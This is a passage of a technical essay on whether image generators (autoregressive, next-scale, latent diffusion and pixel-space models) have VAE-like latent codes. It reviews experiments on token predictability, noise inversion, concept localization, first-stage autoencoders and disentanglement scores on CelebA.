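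A noisy state contains faint information about every part of the picture, whereas a half-finished token sequence specifies the upper half completely and constrains the lower half only through statistical regularities. In the two-pixel example, sampling the first pixel removes 95% of the variance in brightness but only 5% of the variance in contrast. Similarly, the first token in a real image gives a lot of information about its neighbours but little about the opposite corner.

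In *DiSA*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately the remaining tokens can be predicted at different stages of generation. They studied four hybrid models, which generate tokens autoregressively but draw each token, or group of tokens, with a short diffusion process. At each stage they predicted all the remaining tokens at once from the tokens so far. The predicted images were blurry at first and became steadily more accurate. In one of the models, MAR, they also drew 100 alternatives for each next token, and these varied less as generation went on. They could therefore reduce the number of diffusion steps from 50 for early tokens to 5 for late ones with little effect on image quality, whereas cutting the steps for early tokens made the images clearly worse.

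The image is determined gradually, as in diffusion, and the early blur probably has the same cause as the blur in a denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image.

### Fixing the random numbers

An autoregressive model formally has a latent vector made up of the random numbers its sampler uses, because the image is a deterministic function of those numbers and the prompt. *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* (2020) describes a simple version with one uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sampler picks the first when $u_i$ is below 0.5, the second when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise.

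A 256 × 256 image needs only 256 such numbers. But low dimension does not make the vector useful. We can see why from the two pixels, where the autoregressive model draws normal random numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$x_1 = n_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.9\,n_1 + 0.44\,n_2.$$

The first random number affects both pixels, and the second affects only the second pixel. If the model generated the pixels in the opposite order, these roles would swap. The random numbers therefore have preferred axes, unlike a diffusion model's starting noise, but each axis corresponds to a position in the sequence. Neither number changes only brightness or only contrast.

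Training can't rearrange this vector, just as it can't rearrange a diffusion model's starting noise. For a given set of tokens in a given order, the data determine every conditional probability.

With discrete tokens, the image also changes abruptly as the vector varies. In the example above, moving $u_i$ from 0.55 to 0.75 changes nothing, while moving it from 0.79 to 0.81 selects a different token. The new token changes the probabilities for all later tokens, so they may change too, even if their own random numbers stay the same. The earlier a number comes in the vector, the more of the image it can change, from the entire image for the first number to a single token for the last.

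Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination*, measured how such changes spread. They replaced some of the tokens at the start of a real image's sequence and let the model generate the rest. The result generally moved further from the original when they replaced more tokens or chose less similar replacements. It often remained plausible, though. For example, dogs still had coherent legs after moderate changes. Fresh random draws would alter the picture even if the early tokens stayed the same, so the evidence that the replacements matter is the trend with their number and similarity.

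### Recovering the noise behind a picture

Some samplers use more than one random number per token. *Predictive Sampling with Forecasting Autoregressive Models* (2020) draws a separate number from a Gumbel distribution for every possible token at each position. The sampler adds these numbers to the tokens' log probabilities and picks the token with the highest total, which selects each token with the probability the model assigns it. With a codebook of 16,384 entries, an image of 256 tokens would use about 4.2 million random numbers.

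*Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing* (Dao, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of noise to edit real pictures. As in DDIM inversion, the method recovers noise that would have produced the picture, then generates again from that noise with a different prompt. But many sets of noise lead to the same tokens, because the token with the highest total is chosen whether its lead is small or large. The method therefore draws one set that looks fairly typical, except that the correct token's total must beat all the others by a margin of 18.

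Reusing the recovered noise was tested on 700 images with HART, a next-scale model, against a method that kept the coarse maps of the original picture and drew the finer ones with new noise. Reusing the noise cut the squared error in the background by 60%, and the resulting images matched the new prompt slightly better.

The margin explains much of this success. Where the method uses only the recovered noise, a token changes only if the new prompt raises another token's odds against it by a factor of at least $e^{18}$, about 66 million. Without the margin, edits failed to preserve the background. The recovered noise is therefore useful mostly as a record of which tokens the original picture had. An editor can use it without knowing what any single number does, whereas a latent traversal works only if changing one number has a consistent effect.

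### Looking for a code in the activations

Researchers already knew in 2019 that autoregressive image models lack a convenient latent space. In *Natural Image Manipulation for Autoregressive Models Using Fisher Scores*, Yan, Ho and Abbeel (2019) tried two substitutes on PixelCNN models, the activations near the end of the network and the Fisher score. The Fisher score measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the log probability of a given image. They compressed the scores, trained a separate decoder to rebuild images from each substitute, and decoded points halfway between two images' representations.

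On handwritten digits, activations gave slightly better reconstructions than Fisher scores but much worse halfway images, with an FID of 25.4 compared with 5.4 (lower is better). The halfway images from activations looked like two digits laid on top of each other, so the activations preserved the pictures without arranging them in a useful way. For photographs of faces, the result depended on the decoder. With the strongest of the three PixelCNNs, the halfway images from Fisher scores had an FID of 42 compared with 52 for activations using one decoder, and 128 compared with 80 using another.

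Both substitutes come from running the model on a finished image, and the model doesn't use either one when it generates an image. A decoder trained afterwards produces the pictures.

Researchers have also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers applied them to Image GPT, another model that predicts pixels, and found the most useful features in its middle layers. In *Understand Before You Generate* (2025), Yue, Wang and colleagues probed LlamaGen-B, a model that predicts tokens, generating 256 of them in raster order from a class label. They trained probes on its sixth layer, at eight points in the sequence, to identify a picture's ImageNet class. They removed the class label from the model's input so that the probes couldn't read it there.

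Accuracy was extremely low for the first tokens, rose as more of the image became available, and fell after token 192, three quarters of the way down the picture. Yue and colleagues conclude that the model fails to retain information about the image's content.

The early part of this curve supports the idea that no summary exists before the image does. The late fall is harder to interpret, because a probe reads the activations at only one position, while the model can still attend to every earlier token and the activations computed there. The model may not need to copy the class into the activations for the last few rows, where predicting a patch of grass depends mostly on the grass next to it. One could test whether the information is lost by training a probe on all the positions so far.

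Yue and colleagues' attention maps fit this explanation. At every depth and position they show, the model attends mostly to the class label and to tokens near the one it is predicting. Attention weights don't directly measure how much a token affects the output, but the pattern suggests that the label supplies much of the global information and nearby tokens supply the local detail.

Two slightly different views of the same picture can have completely different tokens. If an object moves a little, a good VAE code for position changes a little, but a token sequence may change in many places. A token therefore doesn't consistently represent the same part of an object, and there is no reason to expect that swapping one token for another will have the same effect in different pictures.

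### Training a model to look ahead

These limits come from how the model was trained, and changing the training can partly remove them. Yue and colleagues added losses that make activations more similar across positions in an image and across views of it, and they hid some earlier tokens from the attention layers. Probe accuracy rose from 21% to 55% and no longer fell after token 192. The FID of images generated without guidance improved from 26.3 to 18.4.

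In *Mirai*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about later tokens helps by training LlamaGen-B with several kinds of additional target. Training it to predict the next three tokens at once made its images worse, raising the FID from 6.36 to 7.28. Training a middle layer to match features from three neighbouring positions on the grid instead lowered the FID to 5.22. Those features came from a slowly updated copy of the same model, so the improvement didn't depend on knowledge from another network.

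In longer training runs, matching the activations instead to features from DINOv2, an image encoder that takes the whole image as input, lowered the FID from 5.34 to 4.34. The benefit shrank as DINOv2 received less of the later part of the image. This experiment is less conclusive, because DINOv2 was trained with full access to each image, and restricting its input may damage its features in other ways too.

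Ordinary next-token training evidently leaves out global information that a raster-order model could use. The improved models still generate one token at a time from the prompt and the earlier tokens. Their activations contain a better forecast of the picture, but the random sampling of later tokens determines which picture appears.

### Coarse scales as a partial summary

A next-scale model comes closer to having a summary of the image. If its first three maps have sizes 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 3 × 3, they contain 14 tokens in total, fewer than a single row of the raster-order grid, but they cover the whole picture. The model then adds finer maps, each containing detail that the coarser ones left out.

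The two pixels show how much the order matters. If a model draws their shared brightness first and then their contrast, the random numbers have these effects:

$$x_1 = 0.97\,n_1 + 0.22\,n_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.97\,n_1 - 0.22\,n_2.$$

These effects are nearly the same as those of the VAE's two aligned latents, apart from the VAE's decoder noise. The distribution of images is the same as when the model draws one pixel at a time, but each random number now controls one factor. This alignment comes from the order the model's designers chose, whereas in the VAE it came from a diagonal posterior.

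This works only for factors that differ in scale. An object's colour and its approximate position can both appear in the coarse maps, and the order of the maps does not separate them.

Dao and colleagues' comparison method gives some idea of what the coarse maps contain. When they kept a picture's first maps and generated the rest from a new prompt, the result had the original structure and layout but lost much of the background detail. They also displayed the intermediate stages of HART's process, which has about 14 scales, and a cat or a landscape became recognizable only after the sixth.

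The coarse maps resemble the coarse latents of a deep hierarchical VAE, which almost entirely determined the global features of the face images in Child's work. However, they are not the only influence on the final image, because the prompt also affects every finer map and each map adds new random draws. The first few maps alone also do not show what the picture is of.

### Where a prompt's concepts take effect

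Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, searched for the places in a next-scale model where a concept in the prompt has the most influence. Their main image model is Infinity-8B, which used ten scales in their experiments. A place is a combination of a layer, a scale and a position in that scale's map. The method has four steps:

1. Write many prompts that contain the concept, such as "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", and pair each with a neutral version, such as "a person walking in a snowy forest".
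2. At every place, measure how much the concept's words contribute to the result of the attention step. This depends on both the attention weights and the size of the vectors they multiply.
3. Average the scores over the prompts and rank the places.
4. Generate an image from the original prompt, but at the top 5% of places, give the attention layers the neutral prompt instead.

The researchers tested this on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. They counted detections of nudity and violence, then used ordinary captions to check whether other images got worse. They also tried fine-tuning only the selected places in the model.

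| Infinity-8B | Detections | FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) | Match to ordinary captions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original model | 211 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Nudity, prompt swap | 55 | 52.4 | 28.0 |
| Nudity, fine-tuning | 75 | 29.9 | 31.1 |
| Violence, original model | 1,282 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Violence, prompt swap | 251 | 46.2 | 28.7 |
| Violence, fine-tuning | 306 | 30.1 | 31.0 |

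The prompt swap removed 74% of the nudity detections and 80% of the violence detections. But it also made images for ordinary captions much worse, which contradicts the paper's statement that the swap fully preserves the rest of the scene. Fine-tuning removed somewhat fewer detections and had far smaller side effects.

A control experiment supports the ranking. Across 500 prompts, swapping at the top-ranked 5% of places lowered the image's similarity to the target concept from 0.284 to 0.185 and barely changed its similarity to the background description. Swapping at the bottom 5% had almost no effect. Swapping at a random 5% lowered the target similarity only to 0.252, but also lowered the background similarity from 0.312 to 0.264.

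The places were also consistent across random seeds and prompts. For four concepts, the top 5% overlapped by an average of 90% between seeds and 84% between prompts, counting the places in both sets as a share of the places in either. The overlap between different concepts was about 4%. Layer, scale and position all mattered. Fine-tuning left 159 nudity detections when it was restricted by scale alone, 96 when restricted by layer alone, and 75 when restricted by all three.

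Jiang, Liu and colleagues report that the first two scales account for 94.7% of the concept signal they target. This figure presumably refers to the strength of the signal, though they don't define it precisely. It can't be a share of the selected places, since the first two maps are much too small to contain most of the top 5%.

This need not conflict with the cat that becomes recognizable only after six scales. A concept can influence a picture before it is visible, just as a diffusion model's noisy state can determine someone's hair colour while the face is still invisible. The two results also come from different models.

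The method finds where words in the prompt enter the image, not a code for the concept. A place in the top 5% for "Batman" has no value that someone could raise or lower to make the character more or less like Batman, and the method has nothing to rank if the prompt doesn't mention the concept. The intervention is closest to switching the prompt partway through diffusion, except that the user can also choose the layer and the part of the picture.

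### A model that is not next-scale

Jiang, Liu and colleagues also present results for HunyuanImage-3.0, a large open model from Tencent, and describe it as a next-scale model. But *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), by Tencent's Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, says that the model generates text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion. During image generation, each image token can attend to all the others in the same image, including later ones.

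HunyuanImage-3.0 therefore has noisy states and no sequence of coarse-to-fine token maps. The prompt swap also reduced nudity detections for this model from 652 to 80, but this result is not evidence about next-scale generation. It is unclear what the researchers ranked as a "scale" in this model.

The confusion is understandable because the report calls the whole system an "autoregressive framework". Many recent models handle text and images in one network, and "autoregressive" may describe only how they generate the text. Comparing their internal states requires knowing how they generate the image.

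### Drawing what a hidden state contains

Such unified models allow another kind of experiment, in which the image generator itself is used to show what an activation contains, so no new decoder is needed. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) take the hidden state (the activations) at one word of a text. They adjust its mean and spread to match an earlier or later layer, insert it there in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing", and have the model generate an image.

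Four of the six models studied, including HunyuanImage-3.0, generate images by diffusion. The other two, Liquid and Janus-Pro, are purely autoregressive. In a test of 20 words with two meanings, such as "seal", each sentence used both meanings of a word. Liquid drew the right meaning for both occurrences of 12 words, and Janus-Pro did so for 11.5 (the average over two sentence orders). Both results were far above chance. In a question about where the white bear lives, the hidden state at "bear" produced an image of a polar bear.

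The method can also reveal objects that the text never names. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answer "Africa" without mentioning an elephant. For questions like this, the hidden state at the last word of the object's description produced a picture of the object at least two thirds of the time in each of the five models tested, including Liquid.

Here a single vector does specify something about the whole picture before the model draws any of it, but it acts as part of a prompt. It may specify "elephant", while random sampling still determines which elephant, where it stands and what is behind it. Braun and colleagues also point out that a failure to draw a concept doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks it, because success depends on the word, the layer and the drawing request.

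These experiments concern words rather than half-finished pictures. A natural next step is to take the activations after, say, 64 image tokens and have the model draw from them many times. If many of the drawings agreed about parts of the picture not yet generated, and the finished picture matched them more often than it matched a simple probe's predictions from the prompt and visible tokens alone, the model would have a more definite forecast than probes have found so far.

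## The autoencoders that modern image generators still contain

Most modern image generators, including Stable Diffusion, contain a kind of latent code, which is the output of their first-stage autoencoder or tokenizer. One could object that findings about VAEs should hold for at least this part.

Most findings about VAE latent codes need not apply to the autoencoders in modern image generators, because engineers build these autoencoders to save computation rather than to summarise pictures. Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind suggests thinking of their latents as "advanced pixels" in *Generative modelling in latent space*.

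### How the first stage learns

The encoder and decoder usually train together on several losses at once:

- A regression loss penalises the squared or absolute difference between the original and reconstructed pixels.
- A perceptual loss runs both pictures through another trained network and penalises differences between its internal features.
- An adversarial loss works as in a GAN, rewarding reconstructions that a second network mistakes for real photographs.
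- A small KL term often limits the latents. Tokenizers use a codebook instead.

A traditional VAE has only a regression loss and a KL term, and its reconstructions tend to be blurry. Fine texture makes up very little of the variation in a photograph's pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the squared error, although people notice its absence at once. The perceptual and adversarial losses reward plausible texture, even if it differs from the original. In Dieleman's example of a dog in a field, the reconstruction can have different blades of grass and nobody notices without overlaying the two pictures, but a similar change to the dog's eyes would be obvious.

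Engineers usually scale the KL term down by several orders of magnitude. The formula for linear VAEs illustrates the effect. In the two-pixel example, lowering beta from 1 to one millionth raises the information in the brightness latent from 1.82 to 8.7 nats and in the contrast latent from 0.35 to 7.3 nats, so neither is anywhere near collapse. Dieleman thinks the KL term's main remaining effect is to keep the latents' values within a reasonable range, and calls the "V" in "VAE" vestigial.

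The latents form a grid because the encoder is typically a stack of convolutions, which compute each output from a small neighbourhood of the picture. Three layers that each halve the resolution turn 512 × 512 pixels into 64 × 64 positions, and no layer condenses the whole picture into one list. Engineers keep this layout because the second model's layers are designed for grids, and because an autoencoder that learns only local structure can train on small crops. The drawback is that a patch of blue sky gets as many numbers as a patch of the same size on the dog's face.

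### A factor of 48

In Stable Diffusion's 64 × 64 × 4 grid, 4 numbers replace the 192 colour values of each 8 × 8 pixel patch, a 48-fold reduction. The toy VAE's reduction is about 410-fold, but the bigger difference is that any of its code's ten numbers can change the whole image, while a number in Stable Diffusion's grid mainly affects the area around its own patch. Stable Diffusion also needs more numbers for a larger image.

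For tokens, we can calculate the reduction in bits. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), from NVIDIA, describes a tokenizer that turns each 16 × 16-pixel patch into one of 196,560 codebook entries. One token can therefore hold at most 17.6 bits, compared with 6,144 bits for the raw patch, a 349-fold reduction. A 512 × 512 image still has 1,024 tokens, which can hold about 18,000 bits, whereas two tokens would be enough to give every image in dSprites a unique number.

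### The grid as a bottleneck

Stable Diffusion's grid has low dimension and a learned encoder, like a small VAE's code. The weak KL term hardly limits its rate.

The weak KL term also barely favours any particular set of axes. The diagonal posterior affects training only through that term, so its influence shrinks as beta does. Rotating the two-pixel code by 45 degrees adds 0.83 nats to the loss at a beta of 1, but less than a millionth of a nat at a beta of one millionth. Training could easily end before such a small gradient had any effect.

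The decoder receives only the latent grid, so nearly everything that determines the pixels has to come through it. The decoder reads the grid once, whereas the denoiser works on a grid of the same shape at every sampling step. The grid mostly leaves out texture that people would not miss and keeps the content of the picture. Dieleman reproduces images of Stable Diffusion's latents in which the animals are still easy to recognise.

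A traditional VAE can generate a picture by decoding a random draw from its prior. The same draw for Stable Diffusion's grid would give 16,384 unrelated numbers, whereas an encoded photograph looks like a small, noisy picture with odd colours. The second model has to learn which grids look like encoded photographs. It also determines what the picture shows, and the decoder only renders the result. So even if each number in the grid had a clear local meaning, a latent traversal would reveal little about how the generator represents a dog or a person's age.

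### Compression and ease of modelling

A smaller grid isn't always easier for the second model to learn. Dieleman explains that compression works by removing predictable structure, which generators rely on. Entropy coding, the last stage of JPEG, is an extreme case. It gives common patterns shorter codes and loses no information, but a small change to a picture can change many of the bits, so their pattern is hard to learn. At the other extreme, latents that contained no information would be the easiest to model, but useless.

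Designers therefore have to balance size, faithful reconstruction and ease of modelling. No low-compute test predicts how easy a set of latents will be to model, so designers have to train large generators repeatedly to find out.

The autoencoder and the diffusion model can also be trained together. *SpeeDiff* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did this from scratch and reached a given image quality on ImageNet over 140 times faster than a standard model with a frozen autoencoder. In joint training, the diffusion loss also shapes the encoder and should favour latents that are easy to predict. This brings back some of the pressure that a KL term puts on a VAE's code.

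### Organised but not narrow

Two papers from October 2025 replaced the VAE's encoder with one that other researchers had trained to recognise what is in pictures. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze the DINOv2 encoder, trained a decoder to turn its features back into pixels, and then trained a diffusion transformer to generate the features. They call the encoder and decoder together a representation autoencoder (RAE).

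For a 256 × 256 image, DINOv2 outputs 256 vectors of 768 numbers each. That is 196,608 numbers, as many as the image has pixel values, so DINOv2 does not reduce the dimension. Yet a linear classifier identified the ImageNet class from these features 84.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for Stable Diffusion's latents.

At first, the diffusion transformer did much worse on DINOv2's features than on Stable Diffusion's latents, with FIDs of 23.08 and 7.13 respectively (lower is better). Using more noise during training lowered the FID to 4.81, because the same amount of noise hides less when more numbers describe each patch. Training the decoder on slightly noisy features lowered it to 4.28, and adding a wide but shallow module to the transformer lowered it to 2.16.

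The wide module helps because a narrow denoiser loses part of the noise it has to predict. Zheng and colleagues trained their models to predict the velocity, which is the noise minus the clean features. The noise is independent in all 768 directions, so a network that squeezes each vector into 384 numbers loses half of it. They proved that such a network's average error cannot fall below 0.5, and measured 0.52 when they trained one on a single image. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the limit is 0.625 and the measured error was 0.65. A denoiser that predicts noise therefore needs a wide route from input to output. This may be one reason why U-Nets need skip connections around their narrow middle layer.

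Zheng and colleagues also trained the same transformer directly on pixels. Each patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values, the same as a DINOv2 vector, but the FID was 30.56, compared with 2.16 for DINOv2 vectors. Since the inputs are the same size, the difference must come from how they are organised.

The size of the gap is less certain, because predicting velocity probably put the pixel model at a disadvantage. *PixelU* (2026) reports that an earlier model, JiT, made learning easier in high-dimensional spaces by predicting the clean image instead. Clean images vary in far fewer directions than noise does. *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents* (2026) found that the same change also helps with wide features tuned for reconstruction.

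The other paper, *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used DINOv3, whose features have half as many values as the pixels, and added a small trainable encoder for the colours and fine detail that DINOv3 leaves out. After the same amount of training, and with 25 sampling steps, this model had an FID of 6.57, compared with 22.58 for one that used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder.

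They attribute the improvement to how well the features separate different classes of object, which overlap in ordinary VAE latents. This separation makes the denoiser move in consistent directions within each class, so the sampler can take longer steps without going wrong.

But a VAE can have this organisation too. A third model in the comparison used a VAE with latents aligned to DINO features, and its FID was 7.29, nearly as good as the model without a VAE. Another test suggests that organisation matters for generation. When Shi and colleagues added the detail encoder without matching its output to the scale of DINOv3's features, reconstructions improved but the FID of generated images worsened from 6.12 to 9.03. Matching the scales brought it back to 6.11.

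An encoder's earlier training can therefore produce semantic organisation without a narrow code. But semantic organisation differs from disentanglement. A linear classifier uses all the channels together, so its success doesn't suggest that any single channel controls one factor of the image.

### What wide features lose

Zheng and colleagues report that their autoencoder also reconstructs images better than Stable Diffusion's, with an FID of 0.49 compared with 0.62. But FID compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of originals, so realistic reconstructions can score well even if they don't closely match their individual originals.

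Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators, compared each autoencoder's reconstructions with the original images. It also trained the same kind of diffusion transformer on each autoencoder's latents, trying several noise settings for each. The pixel errors below are converted from its signal-to-noise figures.

| Autoencoder | Numbers per 16 × 16 patch | Reduction | Typical pixel error (0–255 scale) | FID of generated images |
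|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 16 | 48 | 14 | 7.7 |
| FLUX.1 | 64 | 12 | 7.1 | 10.1 |
| FLUX.2 | 128 | 6 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| RAE (DINOv2) | 768 | 1 | 29 | 3.1 |

The RAE's latent code contains by far the most numbers, but its pixel error is the highest. Its encoder, DINOv2, was not trained to preserve exact pixels, so even a wide code can lose detail. This matters most for editing, where users expect the unedited parts of a photograph to stay the same.

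FLUX.1 shows the trade-off Dieleman describes, since its larger latents gave better reconstructions but were harder to model. FLUX.2's latents are larger still, but much easier to model. Black Forest Labs attributes this to a training loss that encourages semantic organisation. The comparison doesn't isolate the loss's effect, because the two autoencoders also differ in size and possibly in other ways.

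### Semantic tokens

Tokenizers are changing in the same way. *Vision Foundation Models as Effective Visual Tokenizers for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) uses a frozen DINOv2 as the tokenizer's encoder. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference*, GLM-Image also uses tokens that carry meaning, such as whether an area contains text, a face or background. For large images, its autoregressive model first generates a preview of about 256 tokens that fixes the layout.

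GLM-Image then turns the tokens into pixels with a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. Diffusion starts from random noise, so the pixels depend on that noise as well as on the tokens, and the same tokens can produce different pictures.

In ordinary token models, the tokenizer's decoder can also receive combinations of tokens that were absent from its training. In *reAR*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's wrong tokens with other wrong ones whose codebook vectors were closer to the correct token's vector, and the decoded images became more like the originals. The decoder responds to the vector stored at a token's position in the codebook, and the position itself has no meaning. When they also trained the model to predict codebook vectors and to cope with errors in earlier tokens, its FID improved from 3.02 to 1.86.

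### What current generators use

Public descriptions of recent generators show several designs in use:

| Generator | Described in | What the main model generates | How it becomes pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | November 2025 | A grid with 32 channels | One pass through a decoder |
| GLM-Image | January 2026 | Semantic tokens | A diffusion decoder |
| HiDream-O1-Image | May 2026 | Patches of pixels | No separate decoder |
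| Z-Image-Turbo (Pixel) | August 2026 | Patches of pixels | A small output module |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B | November 2026 | Tokens | One pass through a decoder |

Black Forest Labs (2025) retrained the latent space from scratch for FLUX.2. Its successor, FLUX 3, appeared in July 2026, and *FLUX 3 Model Overview* describes it as a diffusion transformer for images, video, sound and robot actions. In June 2026, closed models from OpenAI and Google ranked above every open-weight model on the DesignArena leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution*. Outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of these closed models to see whether they contain an autoencoder.

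Some developers have gone back to generating pixels directly. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a generator that has no first-stage autoencoder and makes images of up to 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. Its versions have 8 billion and over 200 billion parameters. It uses a pretrained encoder only for reference pictures that the user supplies. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) attributes the wider revival of pixel-space generation to the limits of separate VAEs, better transformers and more computing power.

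The evidence on whether working in pixels slows learning is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the Z-Image generator, one trained on latents and one on pixels, with the same architecture, data and computing budget. The latent version learned layouts and objects much sooner, and the pixel version never caught up. But *Pyramid-JiT* (Chopra and Chopra, 2026) reports that a pixel model matched the same researchers' earlier latent model after 11.3 times fewer training images. The pixel model also had a different architecture, which predicts the picture at several resolutions, and this may explain the gain. The first comparison is therefore better evidence about the autoencoder itself.

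Jiang, Du and colleagues later combined the two approaches by training a network on latents and then switching it to pixels. The resulting models performed about as well as the original latent models and generated images 3.18 to 4.75 times faster. Pixel training also progressed far more quickly from the latent model's weights than from scratch.

The network therefore kept much of what it had learned about objects and prompts after the autoencoder was removed, which suggests that this knowledge was mainly in the denoiser's weights and not in the latent grid. One could test this by adding feature directions from the latent version of Z-Image to the activations of the pixel version and checking whether they still change the same things in the picture.

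## What returns when a compact code is added

If particular properties of VAEs produced the VAE findings, adding those properties to another generator should reproduce them. Researchers have often run this experiment on diffusion and autoregressive models, though usually to build a more useful model rather than to explain VAEs. They train an encoder to compute a short code from each image and give that code to the generator as input.

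In diffusion models, a short code is enough to provide directions that change a face's age or smile. But it doesn't align single coordinates with single factors, even if all the information about the image has to pass through it. Researchers restored that alignment only when they added something more than the code.

### A code beside the noise

The Diffusion Autoencoders of Preechakul and colleagues give a diffusion model a code of 512 numbers. The denoiser receives the code at every step and uses it to rescale the channels of its activations, so the code affects the whole picture. The encoder and denoiser train together on the usual noise-prediction loss, with no KL term. Editing a photograph takes four steps:

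1. Encode many labelled photographs and train a linear classifier to recognise an attribute, such as smiling, from the codes.
2. Encode the photograph to be edited, and use DDIM inversion to find its starting noise given that code.
3. Move the code along the classifier's weight vector.
4. Generate an image from the new code and the original noise.

Adding a smile changed the mouth and left most of the picture alone, while ageing a face changed many features together. The linear classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.925 over 40 attributes, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Classifiers trained on the codes of StyleGAN, a GAN, scored 0.891.

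These directions mix many coordinates, as they do in GANs. Plain diffusion models also have editing directions in h-space, so editing doesn't require a compact code. A code is more convenient, though, because the same changed code works at every step and nobody has to choose a layer or a noise level.

The starting noise contains the details that the code leaves out. When Preechakul and colleagues rebuilt each photograph from its own code and random noise, the mean squared error was 0.007. When they instead used the noise obtained by inverting that photograph, the error was 0.00006.

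They also varied the code's size, again using random noise. Increasing it from 64 numbers to 512 lowered the perceptual distance between the original and the reconstruction from 0.162 to 0.092. In principle, one real number can store a whole image, but these networks did not learn to pack information that tightly. The code's low dimension therefore limited how much information it carried, even without a KL term.

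### Forcing the image through the code

*Diffusion Bridge Autoencoders for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls this division between code and noise the information split problem. In its model, DBAE, information about the input image reaches the decoder only through the code. A second network expands the code's 512 numbers into a full-size endpoint, which replaces the random starting noise. Ordinary noising would not end at that point, so DBAE adds a term that steers it there. The denoiser receives both the endpoint and the noisy state. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the code determines the whole image.

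| Input to the generator | Numbers | Mean squared error | Perceptual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Autoencoder: code and random noise | 512 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| DBAE: code only | 512 | 0.0025 | 0.072 |
| Diffusion Autoencoder: code and inverted noise | 49,664 | 0.00006 | 0.011 |

DBAE reconstructs pixels more accurately from the same number of values, but its reconstructions are perceptually no closer to the originals. Its error is still about 40 times that of a code combined with inverted noise. The code still leaves out some detail, even though all the information used to reconstruct the image passes through it.

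The code did become more informative. Linear classifiers predicting 40 attributes of CelebA faces from it had an average precision of 0.655, compared with 0.603 for classifiers using a Diffusion Autoencoder's code.

### Aligning single coordinates

Several groups have measured alignment on CelebA with the TAD score. The score excludes attributes that other attributes predict well, and keeps only those that at least one coordinate can detect with an AUROC of 0.75 or more. It is the sum, over these attributes, of the difference in AUROC between the best coordinate and the second best.

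| Model | Addition to the loss or architecture | TAD | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | None | 0.042 | 90.4 |
| Beta-VAE | KL term and diagonal posterior | 0.088 | 99.8 |
| Diffusion Autoencoder | None | 0.155 | 22.7 |
| DBAE | Code as sole path | 0.124 | 11.8 |
| InfoDiffusion | Penalty for departing from the prior | 0.299 | 22.3 |
| DBAE + TC | Sole path and a total-correlation penalty | 0.362 | 13.4 |
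| EncDiff | Separate network for each coordinate, cross-attention | 0.638 | 14.8 |

DBAE's score varies by 0.078, so the sole path made no detectable difference to alignment. Adding a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent, nearly tripled the alignment score. Kim and colleagues changed only the loss between the versions with and without the penalty, so this is the cleanest comparison in the table.

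Earlier evidence suggested that this penalty is not what aligns ordinary VAEs, but it can still favour particular axes. Suppose two independent factors are spread evenly over their ranges, so their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, whose coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because when one is at its extreme the other must be at its midpoint. The penalty therefore discourages this rotation. If the code is normally distributed, as with the two-pixel images, the coordinates stay independent after rotation, so the penalty does not discourage it.

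InfoDiffusion, from Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *InfoDiffusion*, is harder to interpret. It addresses the risk that a powerful diffusion decoder will ignore its code. Its loss has two penalties on the code:

$$(1-\zeta)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] + w\,D\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first penalty is the usual KL term for each image. The second depends only on the average distribution of codes, and $D$ can be any measure of the difference between two distributions. Wang and colleagues got their best results with $\zeta = 1$, which removes the first penalty. The objective then no longer penalizes the amount of information in the code, so a limited rate can't explain the improvement in alignment.

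The second penalty doesn't fully explain it either. Rotating the codes doesn't change their KL divergence from a standard normal prior, so with that choice of $D$ the penalty favours no axes. The result also depends heavily on $w$. On 3D Shapes, the DCI score was 0.342 with $w = 0.01$ but 0.109 with $w = 0.1$, compared with 0.196 for a Diffusion Autoencoder. The reported margins of 0.001 to 0.002 come from different splits of the evaluation data, so they don't measure variation between training runs, which Locatello and colleagues found to be large.

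Latent traversals partly returned. In one InfoDiffusion example, moving a single coordinate from −1.5 to 1.5 controls a smile. But the score of 0.299 is a sum over three attributes, so the best coordinate's AUROC is only about 0.1 higher than the second-best's on average. The gap would be 0.5 if one coordinate predicted an attribute perfectly and the others did no better than chance.

### EncDiff's separate routes

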